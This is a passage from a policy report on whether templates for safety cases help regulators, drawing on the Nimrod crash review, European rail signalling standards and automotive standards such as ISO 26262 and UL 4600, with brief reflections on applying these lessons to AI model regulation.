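BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell the Ministry how much was unfinished when it handed over the work in 2004. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the company's reports, and the project team did not read them carefully either. The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

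The safety case also contained plain factual errors about the aircraft, which the Military Aviation Authority describes in its manual:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area. | The area had neither. |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight. |
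| Insulation kept the outside of the hot-air pipes cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition. |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006. |

If the last estimate was for the whole aircraft, 30 leaks in a year would mean the fleet had flown 30 million hours. That would take more than 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. Anyone who compared the estimate with the maintenance records should have seen that something was wrong.

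People who flew or repaired Nimrods could probably have corrected most of these errors in an afternoon. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

### Twelve faults in military safety cases

Haddon-Cave also listed twelve faults he considered common in military safety cases. He repeated the list eight years later in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He was not writing about templates, so the second column below is inference.

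| Fault | Likely effect of a template |
|---|---|
| The document is too long, often to justify the invoice. | It could help by limiting the length. |
| The language is obscure. | It could help if its own wording is clear. |
| Trivial hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones. | It could make this worse by giving every hazard the same box. |
| For old aircraft, the work becomes a search through decades-old design documents. | Little effect |
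| Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft write the document. | Little effect, though a form is easier to hand to a consultant |
| Operators and maintainers contribute too little. | It could help by requiring their comments. |
| The cost is out of proportion to the risk. | It could help by saving drafting time. |
| The document covers the aircraft as designed and ignores its age. | It could help by asking about present condition. |
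| People write it only to comply, in a repetitive and mechanical format. | It would probably make this worse. |
| Auditors check the process and not the substance. | It could make this worse, because a form is easy to audit. |
| The writers argue that the aircraft is safe and do not look for reasons it might not be. | It depends on the claim printed at the top. |
| The document sits on a shelf. | Little effect |

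A template might therefore reduce several of these faults. But it could worsen others, including two that were central to the Nimrod's failure. The people involved treated the safety case as a compliance exercise, and the people checking it did not look at the substance.

### What the Ministry adopted

Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. (Clymer and colleagues use "risk cases" for different documents, which they want independent experts to write.) He recommended one risk case for each type of aircraft, which the regulator would own and keep up to date throughout the aircraft's life. The regulator and the armed services would write the risk cases themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible,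 proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, and he welcomed the decision (Haddon-Cave, 2009). On 1 April 2010 the Ministry set up a new regulator, now the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The MAA External Audit Panel later reviewed progress on each recommendation.

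The regulator's manual differs from two of the proposals about safety cases. It uses another name, "air system safety case", and it does not make the regulator the owner. While the Ministry is buying an aircraft, the person in charge of the programme owns its safety case. Once the aircraft is in service, ownership passes to a senior officer responsible for flying it, or to an accountable manager if a contractor operates it. The Military Aviation Authority reviews the case and explains that nobody should both prepare a safety argument and declare it acceptable. This seems right, and it applies equally to templates, because a regulator that wrote most of an argument might find it awkward to reject it later.

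The manual also allows several safety cases for one type of aircraft, because operators may use the aircraft in different ways. This is less simple than Haddon-Cave wanted, but a safety case for routine maintenance flights would be a poor guide to the risks of low-level flying at night.

Losing the name "risk case" may matter more than it seems. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that the writers should argue that "the risks are controlled" and say where controls still need work. The manual suggests a more traditional top claim, that the aircraft is safe to operate and that its crews operate it safely. The owner must still show that the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, but the writers start from the conclusion they hope to reach. A template's publisher would choose the top claim for everyone, and could ask the developer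 to start with the most serious remaining risks and then explain why it accepts them. That would make it harder to hide a hazard like H73.

### How far the Nimrod counts against templates

In his speeches, Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on outsourcing. In 2017 he described the Nimrod safety case as entirely outsourced, but his own Review attributes the third phase to the Ministry's project team, which classified the fatal hazard as tolerable. Writing the whole document in-house would have involved people closer to the aircraft, but it would not have saved XV230 if the same team had judged the risk the same way.

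A second cause was the widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe a system is safe have little reason to look hard for evidence against it, whether they are writing freely or filling in a form. An AI developer could easily reason the same way about a new model if the previous version had caused no known harm. A regulator could ask developers what would change their minds, but it could not make them take the question seriously.

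The reviewers' failure is harder to excuse. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Nimrod checks were worse, because even a clerk with a checklist could have noticed that 40% of the hazards were still open. A common form would have helped at this stage, since a portal like the one the FDA uses for device applications would have rejected the document automatically.

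It would have helped only until the project team entered "Tolerable" beside H73, which filled the gap with a wrong answer that looked much like a right one. To catch the error, someone would have had to ask why the risk was rated tolerable, find that the rating depended on a fire suppression system, and discover that the area did not have one.

A prescribed format is the only cause that bears directly on templates, and it has the least evidence behind it. Neither the Review's summary nor Haddon-Cave's speeches attribute the errors in the Nimrod case to a supplied structure. When Haddon-Cave calls the work a "tickbox" exercise, he is describing people's attitude to it, not the layout of the page. BAE Systems may still have followed headings it was given, but those would not explain why its engineers thought the cross-feed duct was off during flight.

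Haddon-Cave's wider complaint about a repetitive, mechanical format is more relevant, as is Kelly's 2008 warning that organisations should worry when every safety case in a field starts to look the same. Both men were describing a habit that developed in an industry whose firms reused their own accepted structures. If every AI developer used the same argument because a regulator's template asked for it, reviewers could no longer treat the similarity as a warning that nobody had thought the argument through.

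Cost-cutting at the Ministry was a further cause, and it had nothing to do with documents. The Ministry's logistics organisation had to reduce its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave finds in *The Nimrod Review*'s chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* that this pressure distracted the project team from the safety case. The team's leader said he felt "abandoned" after a reorganisation removed a level of supervision above him, and the team had delegated management of the safety case to a fairly junior person. People in that position would welcome a template, but would also be the most likely to fill it in without thinking.

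### What the Ministry asks for now

The MOD's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-56) applies to military equipment generally. Its first part contains the requirements, and its second explains how to meet them and helps MOD buyers set safety requirements for contractors. The standard calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case, but its definition does not specify how the argument should be structured.

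The standard also includes a warning that complying with it does not by itself relieve anyone of their legal obligations. A regulator could put a similar warning on a template, which would partly address the worry that a firm might blame the regulator for a flawed argument. A court might still sympathise with a firm that had followed the template exactly.

The MOD publishes a list of typical contents for a safety case report and an online procedure that covers subjects such as using existing safety information and reviewing assumptions. One heading in the procedure covers what to do if the safety case concludes that the system is not safe enough. Any template should cover this too, because a form that only has room for success encourages writers to report it.

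The regulator for military aircraft goes further and refuses to supply a template that people could fill in "with minimal critical analysis". But the Military Aviation Authority does not leave them with a blank page. Its manual includes:

- a checklist of operating conditions, such as night flying, ice, low-level operation and work from ships
- five subjects that each safety case should cover: the context of use, the management of hazards, compliance with regulations, confidence in the case itself, and the organisation's safety management
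- open questions on each subject for four stages, from the first plans to service
- a worked example, marked as not for use as a template

The worked example concerns aircrew competence. The obvious claim, that all aircrew are qualified for their tasks, would be false for a training unit, which has to fly with people who are not yet qualified. The writer changes the claim to say that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor, and then has to find evidence about the instructors and the training courses as well. If a template had printed the obvious claim, a training unit in a hurry might simply have agreed with it.

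The example also distinguishes documents from the activities that keep them accurate. A pilot's logbook can show that the pilot has flown enough recently, but only if it is up to date, so the writer also needs evidence that supervisors check the logbooks every month. A template could encourage this by including fields for who last checked each piece of evidence and what they found, not just for its reference number.

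Some of the open questions might have exposed mistakes in the Nimrod safety case. One is whether anyone is using the aircraft, or planning to use it, differently from what its designers intended. Another is how far in-service safety reports support or contradict the assumed effectiveness of the controls. If BAE Systems had put these questions to crews and mechanics, honest answers to the first might have revealed that the cross-feed duct was on throughout the flight, and honest answers to the second would have brought up the fuel leaks. But the company could have answered both without consulting them, using the same mistaken assumptions.

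In the table of six degrees of standardisation, this approach falls between a contents list and a list of hazards to address. The regulator decides which subjects matter and what reviewers will ask, and the owner writes the argument. AI regulators could borrow the method quite easily, but answers to its open-ended questions take a lot of work to review because they differ from one aircraft to the next, and reviewers have to know enough to recognise a weak one.

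### What audits have found

Problems with safety cases persisted after the Nimrod Review exposed them. The Military Aviation Authority's own audits found that the development and use of safety cases were poorly defined and therefore poorly understood, especially while the Ministry was buying aircraft and bringing them into service. It also found that safety cases were too often just stores of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim. In 2009 the DESB, a defence safety board, reported that safety cases for land equipment also needed improvement.

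The Authority commissioned research from Niteworks, a partnership of the Ministry, industry and academics. In its 2016 report, Niteworks recommended that regulations clearly define the safety case as an argument that depends on the context of use and continues through the aircraft's life. It also found that many safety cases dealt with equipment risks separately from the rest, which made it hard to see how those risks affected the overall claim of safety. The manual's model and open questions are largely a response to that research.

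Firms and project teams that had no template still collected documents without explaining them, which weakens the case for leaving the argument entirely to the owner. More guidance was a reasonable response, but the audit findings came before the manual, so they cannot show whether open questions work better than a form would have.

DE&S, the Ministry's procurement arm, credits the Review with far-reaching improvements in aviation safety. Better safety cases may have contributed, but the Ministry also created an independent regulator, made named people responsible for risks to life and reformed accident investigation. Any of these could have made flying safer even if the safety cases had stayed as bad as before. The Authority could test whether the manual's questions help by asking crews and mechanics to count the wrong statements about the aircraft in some safety cases from before and after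 it introduced the questions.

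## Does a fixed structure make approvals reusable? Evidence from rail

A signalling manufacturer may sell the same equipment to several national railways, each with its own safety authority. If every authority assessed the equipment from scratch, the manufacturer would make much the same safety argument each time. European railways try to avoid this by separating the argument about a product from the argument about the place where a railway installs it.

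The structure comes from EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling. It is used with EN 50126, which covers the wider process of managing reliability and safety throughout a system's life. The British version of the latest edition, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), describes EN 50129 as the common European base for accepting such systems. According to Ricardo's *Safety Management*, EU technical rules require firms to use EN 50129 when they change the European Train Control System, which shows signalling instructions in the driver's cab.

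### The prescribed parts

EN 50129 divides a safety case into six parts. The table shows what goes in each, using a more detailed checklist from the Irish rail regulator that includes all six (O'Sullivan, *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*).

| Part | What the applicant supplies |
|---|---|
| Definition of the system | Exactly what is changing, including version numbers, location, interfaces and operating environment |
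| Quality management report | How the project controls design, suppliers, manufacturing and faulty work |
| Safety management report | The hazards, the risk assessment, the limits of tolerable risk, and checks that the system meets its safety requirements |
| Technical safety report | Evidence that the system works correctly, reacts acceptably to faults and copes with its surroundings, plus any conditions its users must observe |
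| Related safety cases | The other safety cases that this one depends on, and how it meets their conditions |
| Conclusion | An argument from the evidence that the change is adequately safe if people observe the stated conditions |

Applicants must keep every heading and, if a section is irrelevant, briefly explain why. For most of the checklist, they supply descriptions, records and references, and they leave the overall argument to the conclusion. The checklist is close to a contents list, although EN 50129 also has compulsory annexes on how hardware components fail and on techniques for avoiding faults.

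The Irish regulator also wants an expert to review the document for completeness and plausibility before the applicant submits it. O'Sullivan considers it acceptable for the reviewer to use a checklist against every clause. Like the completeness check on the FDA's form, such a checklist is better at catching a missing section than a weak argument.

### One component in two countries

*Railway applications* (2007), a guide from CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical equipment, defines the three levels at which rail engineers write safety cases. The first covers a generic product, which performs certain functions at a stated level of performance and in stated conditions. The second covers a generic application, a system for a whole category of uses, with settings that each railway can adjust. The third covers a specific application, which is one installation.

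Suppose a manufacturer makes an axle counter, which detects whether a train is on a stretch of track by counting the wheels that enter and leave. In a generic product safety case, the manufacturer argues that the counter is reliable between −25 °C and 55 °C, as long as staff check that the track is empty before resetting it. A generic application safety case covers a level crossing system that turns on the warning lights when the counter detects a train. Ireland and Norway each want to install this system at a crossing that needs 30 seconds of warning.

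The counter has to be far enough from the crossing that the fastest train takes 30 seconds to get there. Irish trains on this imaginary line travel at up to 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, so the distance is 27.8 × 30, or about 833 metres. The Norwegian trains travel at 160 km/h and need about 1,333 metres.

| Part of the argument | Irish crossing | Norwegian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The counter detects trains reliably. | Refer to the product safety case. | Refer to the product safety case. |
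| The lights come on when the counter detects a train. | Refer to the application safety case. | Refer to the application safety case. |
| The counter is far enough away. | Show that 833 metres is enough. | Show that 1,333 metres is enough. |
| The temperature stays within the limits. | Show this from local weather records. | Winters reach −35 °C, so add a heated housing or test the counter again. |
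| Staff check the track before a reset. | Show that Irish rules and training ensure this. | Show that Norwegian rules and training ensure this. |

The first two rows carry over, but the rest need a new argument. If the Norwegian team copied the Irish distance, drivers on the road would get only 19 seconds of warning, even though every claim about the counter itself would still be true.

For each condition in a related safety case, the Irish checklist requires the applicant either to show that the project meets it or to pass it on as a condition for whoever uses the system next. For example, the manufacturer can't check the track before a reset, so it must pass that condition on to the railway's staff. O'Sullivan lets applicants refer to generic safety cases to avoid repeating work, but only a project's specific safety case can support an approval.

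### How much work this saves

Cross-acceptance, in which one country's authority accepts a system that another has approved, applies only to the generic levels, and BSI explicitly excludes specific applications. In the example, the Norwegian authority could rely on the existing assessment of the counter and spend its time on the distance, the cold and the staff. Its assessors would also know where to find the manufacturer's conditions.

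EN 50129 also means that a firm that has shown compliance with the railway standards does not need a further evaluation against EN 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics.

But good evidence of how often cross-acceptance works, or how much it saves, is hard to find. CENELEC wrote its guide because experience with EN 50129 showed that cross-acceptance needed more explanation. The guide generally assumes that the equipment already performs safely in its current setting and that the new setting is similar. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2018), the next edition of the standard, gave the structure of the safety case its own clause and replaced the guide. Clearer instructions probably helped, but they aren't evidence that authorities became more willing to trust each other's approvals.

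National differences also remain within the common structure. The Irish checklist strongly recommends listing hazards in the same order as the regulator's own lists, so that assessors can check efficiently for gaps. A manufacturer that arranged its evidence for another country may therefore have to rearrange it. Software also makes reuse harder. The trade magazine Rail Engineer describes it as perhaps the biggest factor in persuading potential users that equipment can move to another railway without full revalidation.

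Reusable approvals can also become outdated. BSI notes that after a partial modification, the new part of a system may comply with the current edition of the standard while the rest complies only with an older one. An assessor then has to know which edition applies to which part.

A failure in Wales involved software that had no generic safety case. On 20 October 2017, the signalling system on the Cambrian Coast line stopped sending temporary speed restrictions to four trains, according to RAIB's official accident investigation, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30 km/h, but there was no accident.

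Slides on the investigation, *Investigating Software Failures*, report that the railway had accepted the software involved without a generic product safety case or an equivalent. The argument that later projects would have relied on did not exist, and the approval process still let the system enter service. A generic safety case might have exposed the problem. But the software's safety requirements were poorly defined and the hazard analysis had not dealt with this type of failure, so a safety case based on the same work could have repeated its mistakes.

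### When the document becomes the deadline

Some practitioners think the rail industry pays too much attention to the finished document. In the conference talk *Misuse of safety cases*, Weits and Stanghellini (2019) describe three ways of producing a safety case. They jokingly call their story fiction and admit that it is rather black and white, so it is opinion based on experience, mostly from the supplier's side, not data.

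In the approach they call "collect", an outside consultant arrives near the end of a project and gathers whatever evidence exists. This resembles the outsourcing that the Nimrod Review criticised. In "pull", a safety manager inside the firm asks for evidence during development, but most of it still arrives in the last few weeks. In "push", which they favour, the safety process produces evidence from the start and the safety case summarises the results.

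They illustrate "pull" with a conversation about postponed tests. The tester can't give a date for the tests because the equipment isn't available. Much later, with the safety case due in a month, the project manager offers extra staff and asks which tests are "minimally needed" for it. By then, it may be too late to fix a serious problem by changing the design, so the project adds restrictions and workarounds instead.

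Weits and Stanghellini blame this partly on how managers measure progress. Managers can easily check whether the safety case is finished and whether the independent assessor has accepted it, but measuring how well a firm is managing safety is much harder. Customers can't see that work either, so they use the safety case as leverage. The firm then puts off other safety tasks until the deadline approaches, which makes customers trust it less and rely on the document more.

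They point out that the first part of EN 50126 has only a few pages on the safety case and that almost all the rest is about managing reliability and safety. EN 50129 covers the safety case at greater length, but its clause on the structure and content of a safety case takes up only about 12 of roughly 140 pages in the 2026 edition. The industry has made the safety case, which summarizes the work, its main milestone.

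The fixed headings are not the cause, since a free-form safety case with the same deadline could go wrong in the same way. But projects also reportedly tend to freeze the version of the system covered by the safety case, even when a proposed change has nothing to do with safety. A reusable approval may worsen this problem, because if ten railways rely on the approval of one version, the manufacturer has even more reason not to change it.

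A regulator can discourage last-minute collection to some extent. The Irish checklist includes a question about which stage of the project each revision of the safety case belongs to. Applicants can also refer to their safety plan instead of repeating it, but only for things the project has already achieved, so a postponed test would not count.

### Why Britain replaced one kind of safety case

Britain's *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* applied to companies rather than equipment. A train operator or infrastructure company had to describe how it managed safety across its operations and get the regulator to accept the description. Britain updated these rules in 2000, then replaced them in 2006 with safety certificates for train operators and similar authorisations for infrastructure managers. Signalling equipment still needed safety cases under EN 50129.

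The new rules implemented a European directive that aimed to create a single railway market. The impact assessment in the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) also gives domestic reasons. Officials wanted less bureaucracy, and wanted inspectors to spend less time assessing safety cases and more time checking "on the ground" that operators were controlling risks.

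| | Safety case before 2006 | Certificate or authorisation from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| How long acceptance lasted | One acceptance, with a review after three years | Up to five years |
| Whether the regulator could revoke it | No provision for this | Yes |
| What happened when arrangements changed | The regulator had to agree to important changes first. | The company had to notify the regulator but did not need formal agreement. |

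Officials expected more inspection to improve safety but could not estimate by how much. The regulator later commissioned an evaluation, GL Noble Denton's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2010), which surveyed the industry four times. In the last survey, 6 of 11 respondents said certificates cost less than safety cases, and 5 of 10 said applying took less time. But 16 of 23 thought safety standards had not changed. The evaluators could not get figures on how inspectors divided their time, so they could not confirm that the main domestic aim had been met.

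These opinions are few, but they fit the modest size of the change. The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) describes the new duty to have a safety management system as "similar" to the old safety case regime. Companies still had to write down how they managed safety. A template for AI safety cases might save reviewers time in the same way, but the regulator would still have to decide to spend the time saved on questioning engineers.

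The certificate also had a general part, about the operator's safety management, and a part about its arrangements on a particular network. According to ORR's *Impact of ROGS*, a 2025 review recommended merging the two to simplify applications. The split was presumably more useful before Britain left the EU, when an operator could use the general part in other European countries. There is little reason to keep a reusable part separate if few operators reuse it.

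### What an AI regulator could reuse

A general-purpose AI model seems an obvious candidate for a generic product, because one developer trains it and thousands of firms build on it. The developer could write one safety case for the model, and another might cover a class of uses, such as customer service. Each firm would then argue only for its own product.

But an axle counter has one job, while a general-purpose model has many, which is also why the pump template would suit such models badly. An inability argument might be easier to reuse. If a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, that is probably true whether a bank or a travel agency uses it. The argument would still need conditions, such as customers not fine-tuning the model or connecting it to specialist biology software.

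A safeguard could also be the reusable component. A filter that blocks questions about weapons has one function, and a developer can measure how often it fails. But that failure rate may not hold for a different model. Attackers also look for new ways around a filter, whereas the Norwegian winters that strain an axle counter don't change in response to its design.

An approval for any component would have to name an exact version, because a product name is not enough if the developer can change the model behind it. This could lead to the freezing that Weits and Stanghellini describe, and a developer might even delay a security fix to keep an approval.

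EN 50129 treats general-purpose equipment differently from purpose-built signalling. Its provisions for pre-existing items cover power supplies and display screens, because signalling firms buy them to use in a larger system. A firm that builds on an AI model could likewise treat the model as a bought-in part and argue that its own product stays safe when the model makes a mistake. This argument might work for a booking assistant if ordinary software checks every booking. It would be much harder to make for an agent that can run any program on a company's computers.

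The rule about inherited conditions would be the easiest part to copy. If a developer's safety case depends on a filter staying on, each firm using the model would have to show that it keeps the filter on, or pass the condition to its own customers. A regulator could check compliance without reassessing the model.

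## Can a standard keep up with a new technology? Evidence from automotive

The ISO 26262 standard, published in 2011, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems and prescribes the documents that support the safety case. UL 4600, a 2020 standard for self-driving vehicles, lists subjects the safety case must address but leaves the argument to the developer.

### The argument behind ISO 26262

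Under ISO 26262, a safety case is an argument that a system's safety requirements are complete and that evidence from its development satisfies them. Birch, Rivett and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment*, point out that the standard gives no practical advice on writing or reviewing this argument. But it implies one, because every manufacturer has to take the same steps:

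1. Engineers list the dangerous events that a malfunction could cause. They rate each by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the people at risk could avoid the harm (its "controllability").
2. They set a safety goal for each event.
3. They decide how the car will detect the fault and limit its effects.
4. They turn these decisions into technical requirements, then into requirements for hardware and software.

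For each step, the standard prescribes documents, called work products, and methods for producing them. For example, engineers might inject faults to test the system, then record the results in an integration testing report.

The reasoning that connects one step to the next is missing. Birch and colleagues illustrate this with an electric car that might speed up by itself while the driver is manoeuvring among pedestrians. The safety goal is that the car's acceleration must not exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than a second. An assessor can easily check whether the car met this goal in tests, but not why 1.5 m/s² is safe. At that rate the car gains an extra 5.4 km/h every second, and after two seconds it is three metres further forward than the driver intended. Birch and colleagues answer that the driver can still stop before hitting anyone. That depends on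 how quickly drivers react and how close the pedestrians are, so an assessor who reads the reasoning knows to ask for evidence on both.

Manufacturers did not usually write this reasoning down. Early assessments under ISO 26262 covered only work products and processes, so assessors had to search through documents and interview engineers to find out why the engineers had made their choices. Suppliers likewise gave carmakers long lists of requirements without explaining how these met the safety goals. In extreme cases, the safety case did little more than repeat the standard's requirements in another form and served as an index of completed documents. Birch and colleagues, who mostly worked for carmakers, suppliers and engineering consultancies, based these observations on their experience with a standard that was then two years old, and did not count how many safety cases had the problem.

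### Deriving a template from the standard

The McMaster University group behind the infusion pump template and researchers from Toyota also tried to turn ISO 26262 into a template. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues convert the standard's clauses into claims. Their "Flip-It" principle reverses a sequence of steps. Under ISO 26262, the manufacturer defines the system, plans the safety work, analyses the hazards and then designs safety measures. In the template, the claim about safety measures is at the top. The claim about hazards supports it, a claim that a safety plan exists supports the hazard claim, and the definition of the system is at the bottom.

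The group could apply this principle to 218 of the standard's 349 core requirements, and had not yet found a requirement that it could not fit into the template. But this coverage is little evidence of how good the argument is. A manufacturer may need a plan before it analyses hazards, but having a plan doesn't make the analysis right. The group's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Six claims in the example are that the manufacturer has "described adequately" such things as the system's operating constraints and what could happen if it falls short, and one well-written document could support all six.

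Two other principles are more useful. The first covers claims that depend on a complete list, such as the claim that the manufacturer has dealt with all hazards. To these, the template adds a claim that the manufacturer searched hard enough for other hazards. The second turns the qualities that ISO 26262 requires of certain documents into acceptance criteria. The first principle applies to only about 1% of the standard's requirements, and the second to only about 5%. Chowdhury's 2021 thesis shows only part of the finished template.

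Any template derived from a standard also inherits the standard's scope. ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions, so even a perfect template based on it would not cover a car whose electronics all work but whose software fails to recognise a pedestrian.

### Taking away the driver

That gap mattered much more once developers tried to automate driving. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough. But *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) found that both standards still assumed human supervision.

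Engineers could easily miss this assumption in the electric car example. Birch and colleagues had already given the hazard the worst rating for controllability, so removing the driver would not change the rating. The safety goal and the test report could also stay the same. Only the written reasoning would show that the argument relied on someone being there to brake, so a safety case that was only an index of documents would look as complete as before. The driving software might brake instead, but the developer would need new evidence that it would detect the fault in time.

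### Prompts and permitted omissions

UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's standard. Each clause contains a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which are topics and pitfalls for the developer to consider. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* lists four grades of prompt, which work roughly like this:

| Grade | What the developer may do |
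|---|---|
| Mandatory | It must address the prompt in every safety case. |
| Required | It may leave the prompt out only if it cannot apply to the vehicle, and must explain why. |
| Highly recommended | It may leave the prompt out if it records a good reason. |
| Recommended | It may ignore the prompt. |

The middle two grades are forms of "comply or explain". For instance, the standard highly recommends adding up all of a vehicle's risks instead of judging each one separately, so a developer that doesn't has to explain why. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the lists of prompts as non-exhaustive and expects developers to add their own.

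The developer also decides what "safe" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a vehicle is safe under UL 4600 if its remaining risk is acceptable, and that the safety case defines what is acceptable. UL confirms that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria. A developer could therefore conform while accepting a high risk, although anyone who read the safety case could see this.

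*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the developer doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone outside the company, so few outsiders may get to read it. Experts in the development team assess the technical substance. An independent assessor, who may also work for the company, mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. ISO 26262, by contrast, requires assessors to judge whether the product itself is safe enough.

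### The clause on perception

Clause 8.4.1 covers perception, the part of the system that detects people and objects. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the version that went to a vote before publication. The developer must support a claim that perception performs acceptably, and must report at least the rates of false negatives (real objects that the system misses) and false positives (reported objects that aren't there). The developer can add "other relevant metrics". The clause does not prescribe how to run the tests.

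Requiring both figures makes sense because a developer can make the system more sensitive so that it misses fewer people, but the car may then brake for shadows. The developer still has to decide which objects to count, at what distance and in what weather, and what rates are low enough.

Suppose a system takes ten images a second and misses pedestrians in 5% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in five consecutive images would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But if the system doesn't recognise people in wheelchairs, it may miss a wheelchair user in every image. The developer could report the same 5% in either case. The SMIRK team found a weakness with children in its simulated braking system, and an average could hide that kind of weakness too.

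A careful developer would use the "other relevant metrics" to report how often the system misses someone several times in a row, and would give separate results for different kinds of pedestrian. But a developer could report only the two required figures and still satisfy an assessor who was checking for completeness.

### Comparing Uber and Waymo

Uber's self-driving unit and Waymo both published accounts of their approach to safety in 2020. Uber's was a framework for a safety case. Nat Beuse, the unit's head of safety, told Mobility Engineering that the top claim was that the vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". The framework divides this claim into five: that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

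*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) is organised around methods. It describes how Waymo analyses hazards and tests its vehicles, then how the company combines the results with engineering judgement to decide whether the vehicles are ready for a particular set of conditions. To find out how the vehicles handle pedestrians, a reader would look under "proficient" in Uber's framework but would have to combine information from several of Waymo's methods. Neither document is a completed safety case with all its evidence, so outsiders can compare the companies' reasoning but can't check whether the evidence supports it.

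UL 4600 would not have made the two much easier to compare, because it doesn't tell developers what a safety case should look like. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, later published a framework with the same five headings as Uber's. Those two frameworks are easy to compare, but only because Aurora's developed from Uber's.

### A crash and an incomplete report

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

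Pulling over made the injuries worse in this crash, although it is normally a sensible response and a developer might well list it as a safeguard in a safety case. A prompt asking when the fallback manoeuvre could itself be dangerous might have exposed the problem, if the engineers had thought of a person trapped under the car.

Cruise's first reports to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, left out the fact that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. NHTSA collects crash reports on a standard form with space to describe what happened, but the form did not prevent Cruise from leaving out the most important fact.

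Regulators have since found a more general problem in how driverless cars behave. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to keep their vehicles out of the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. It would be useful to know what the developers' safety cases had claimed about emergency vehicles.

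### What regulators require in 2026

| | Status in 2026 | Role of the safety case | Template for the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules in June. | Central to both | No, but guidance on structure is in draft |
| Britain | Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and the government has planned full implementation for late 2027. | Detailed rules to follow | None in the Act |
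| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 dates from 2022. | The manufacturer submits a "safety concept" for assessment. | Only for the approval certificate |
| United States | There is no federal regulation specific to automated driving, but NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. | Possible chapter in the guidance | No |

The UN rules are Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises the draft of the global regulation. Manufacturers must argue that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, define the conditions in which it will drive, run an audited safety management system and monitor vehicles on the road. The vehicle's driving must not cause a collision, but the rules set no numerical targets.

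Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. One manufacturer might apply this standard by comparing its vehicle with a model of a careful driver, and another by listing the behaviour expected of one. Two safety cases could therefore make the same top claim but mean different things by it. In May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

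The draft UN guidance covers the structure of a safety case and includes templates for reporting incidents, but adds no new obligations. One proposed passage would let assessors use the safety claims to choose test scenarios, including some outside the vehicle's intended conditions, so they could then test the argument as well as read it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

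Even the incident forms have been hard to get right. In October 2026 Britain submitted a list of faults in the new rules, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The list included missing template rows, undefined units, conflicting ways of recording which part of a vehicle was damaged, and requirements with no matching instructions for assessors. A template for a whole safety argument would have many more places for such mistakes.

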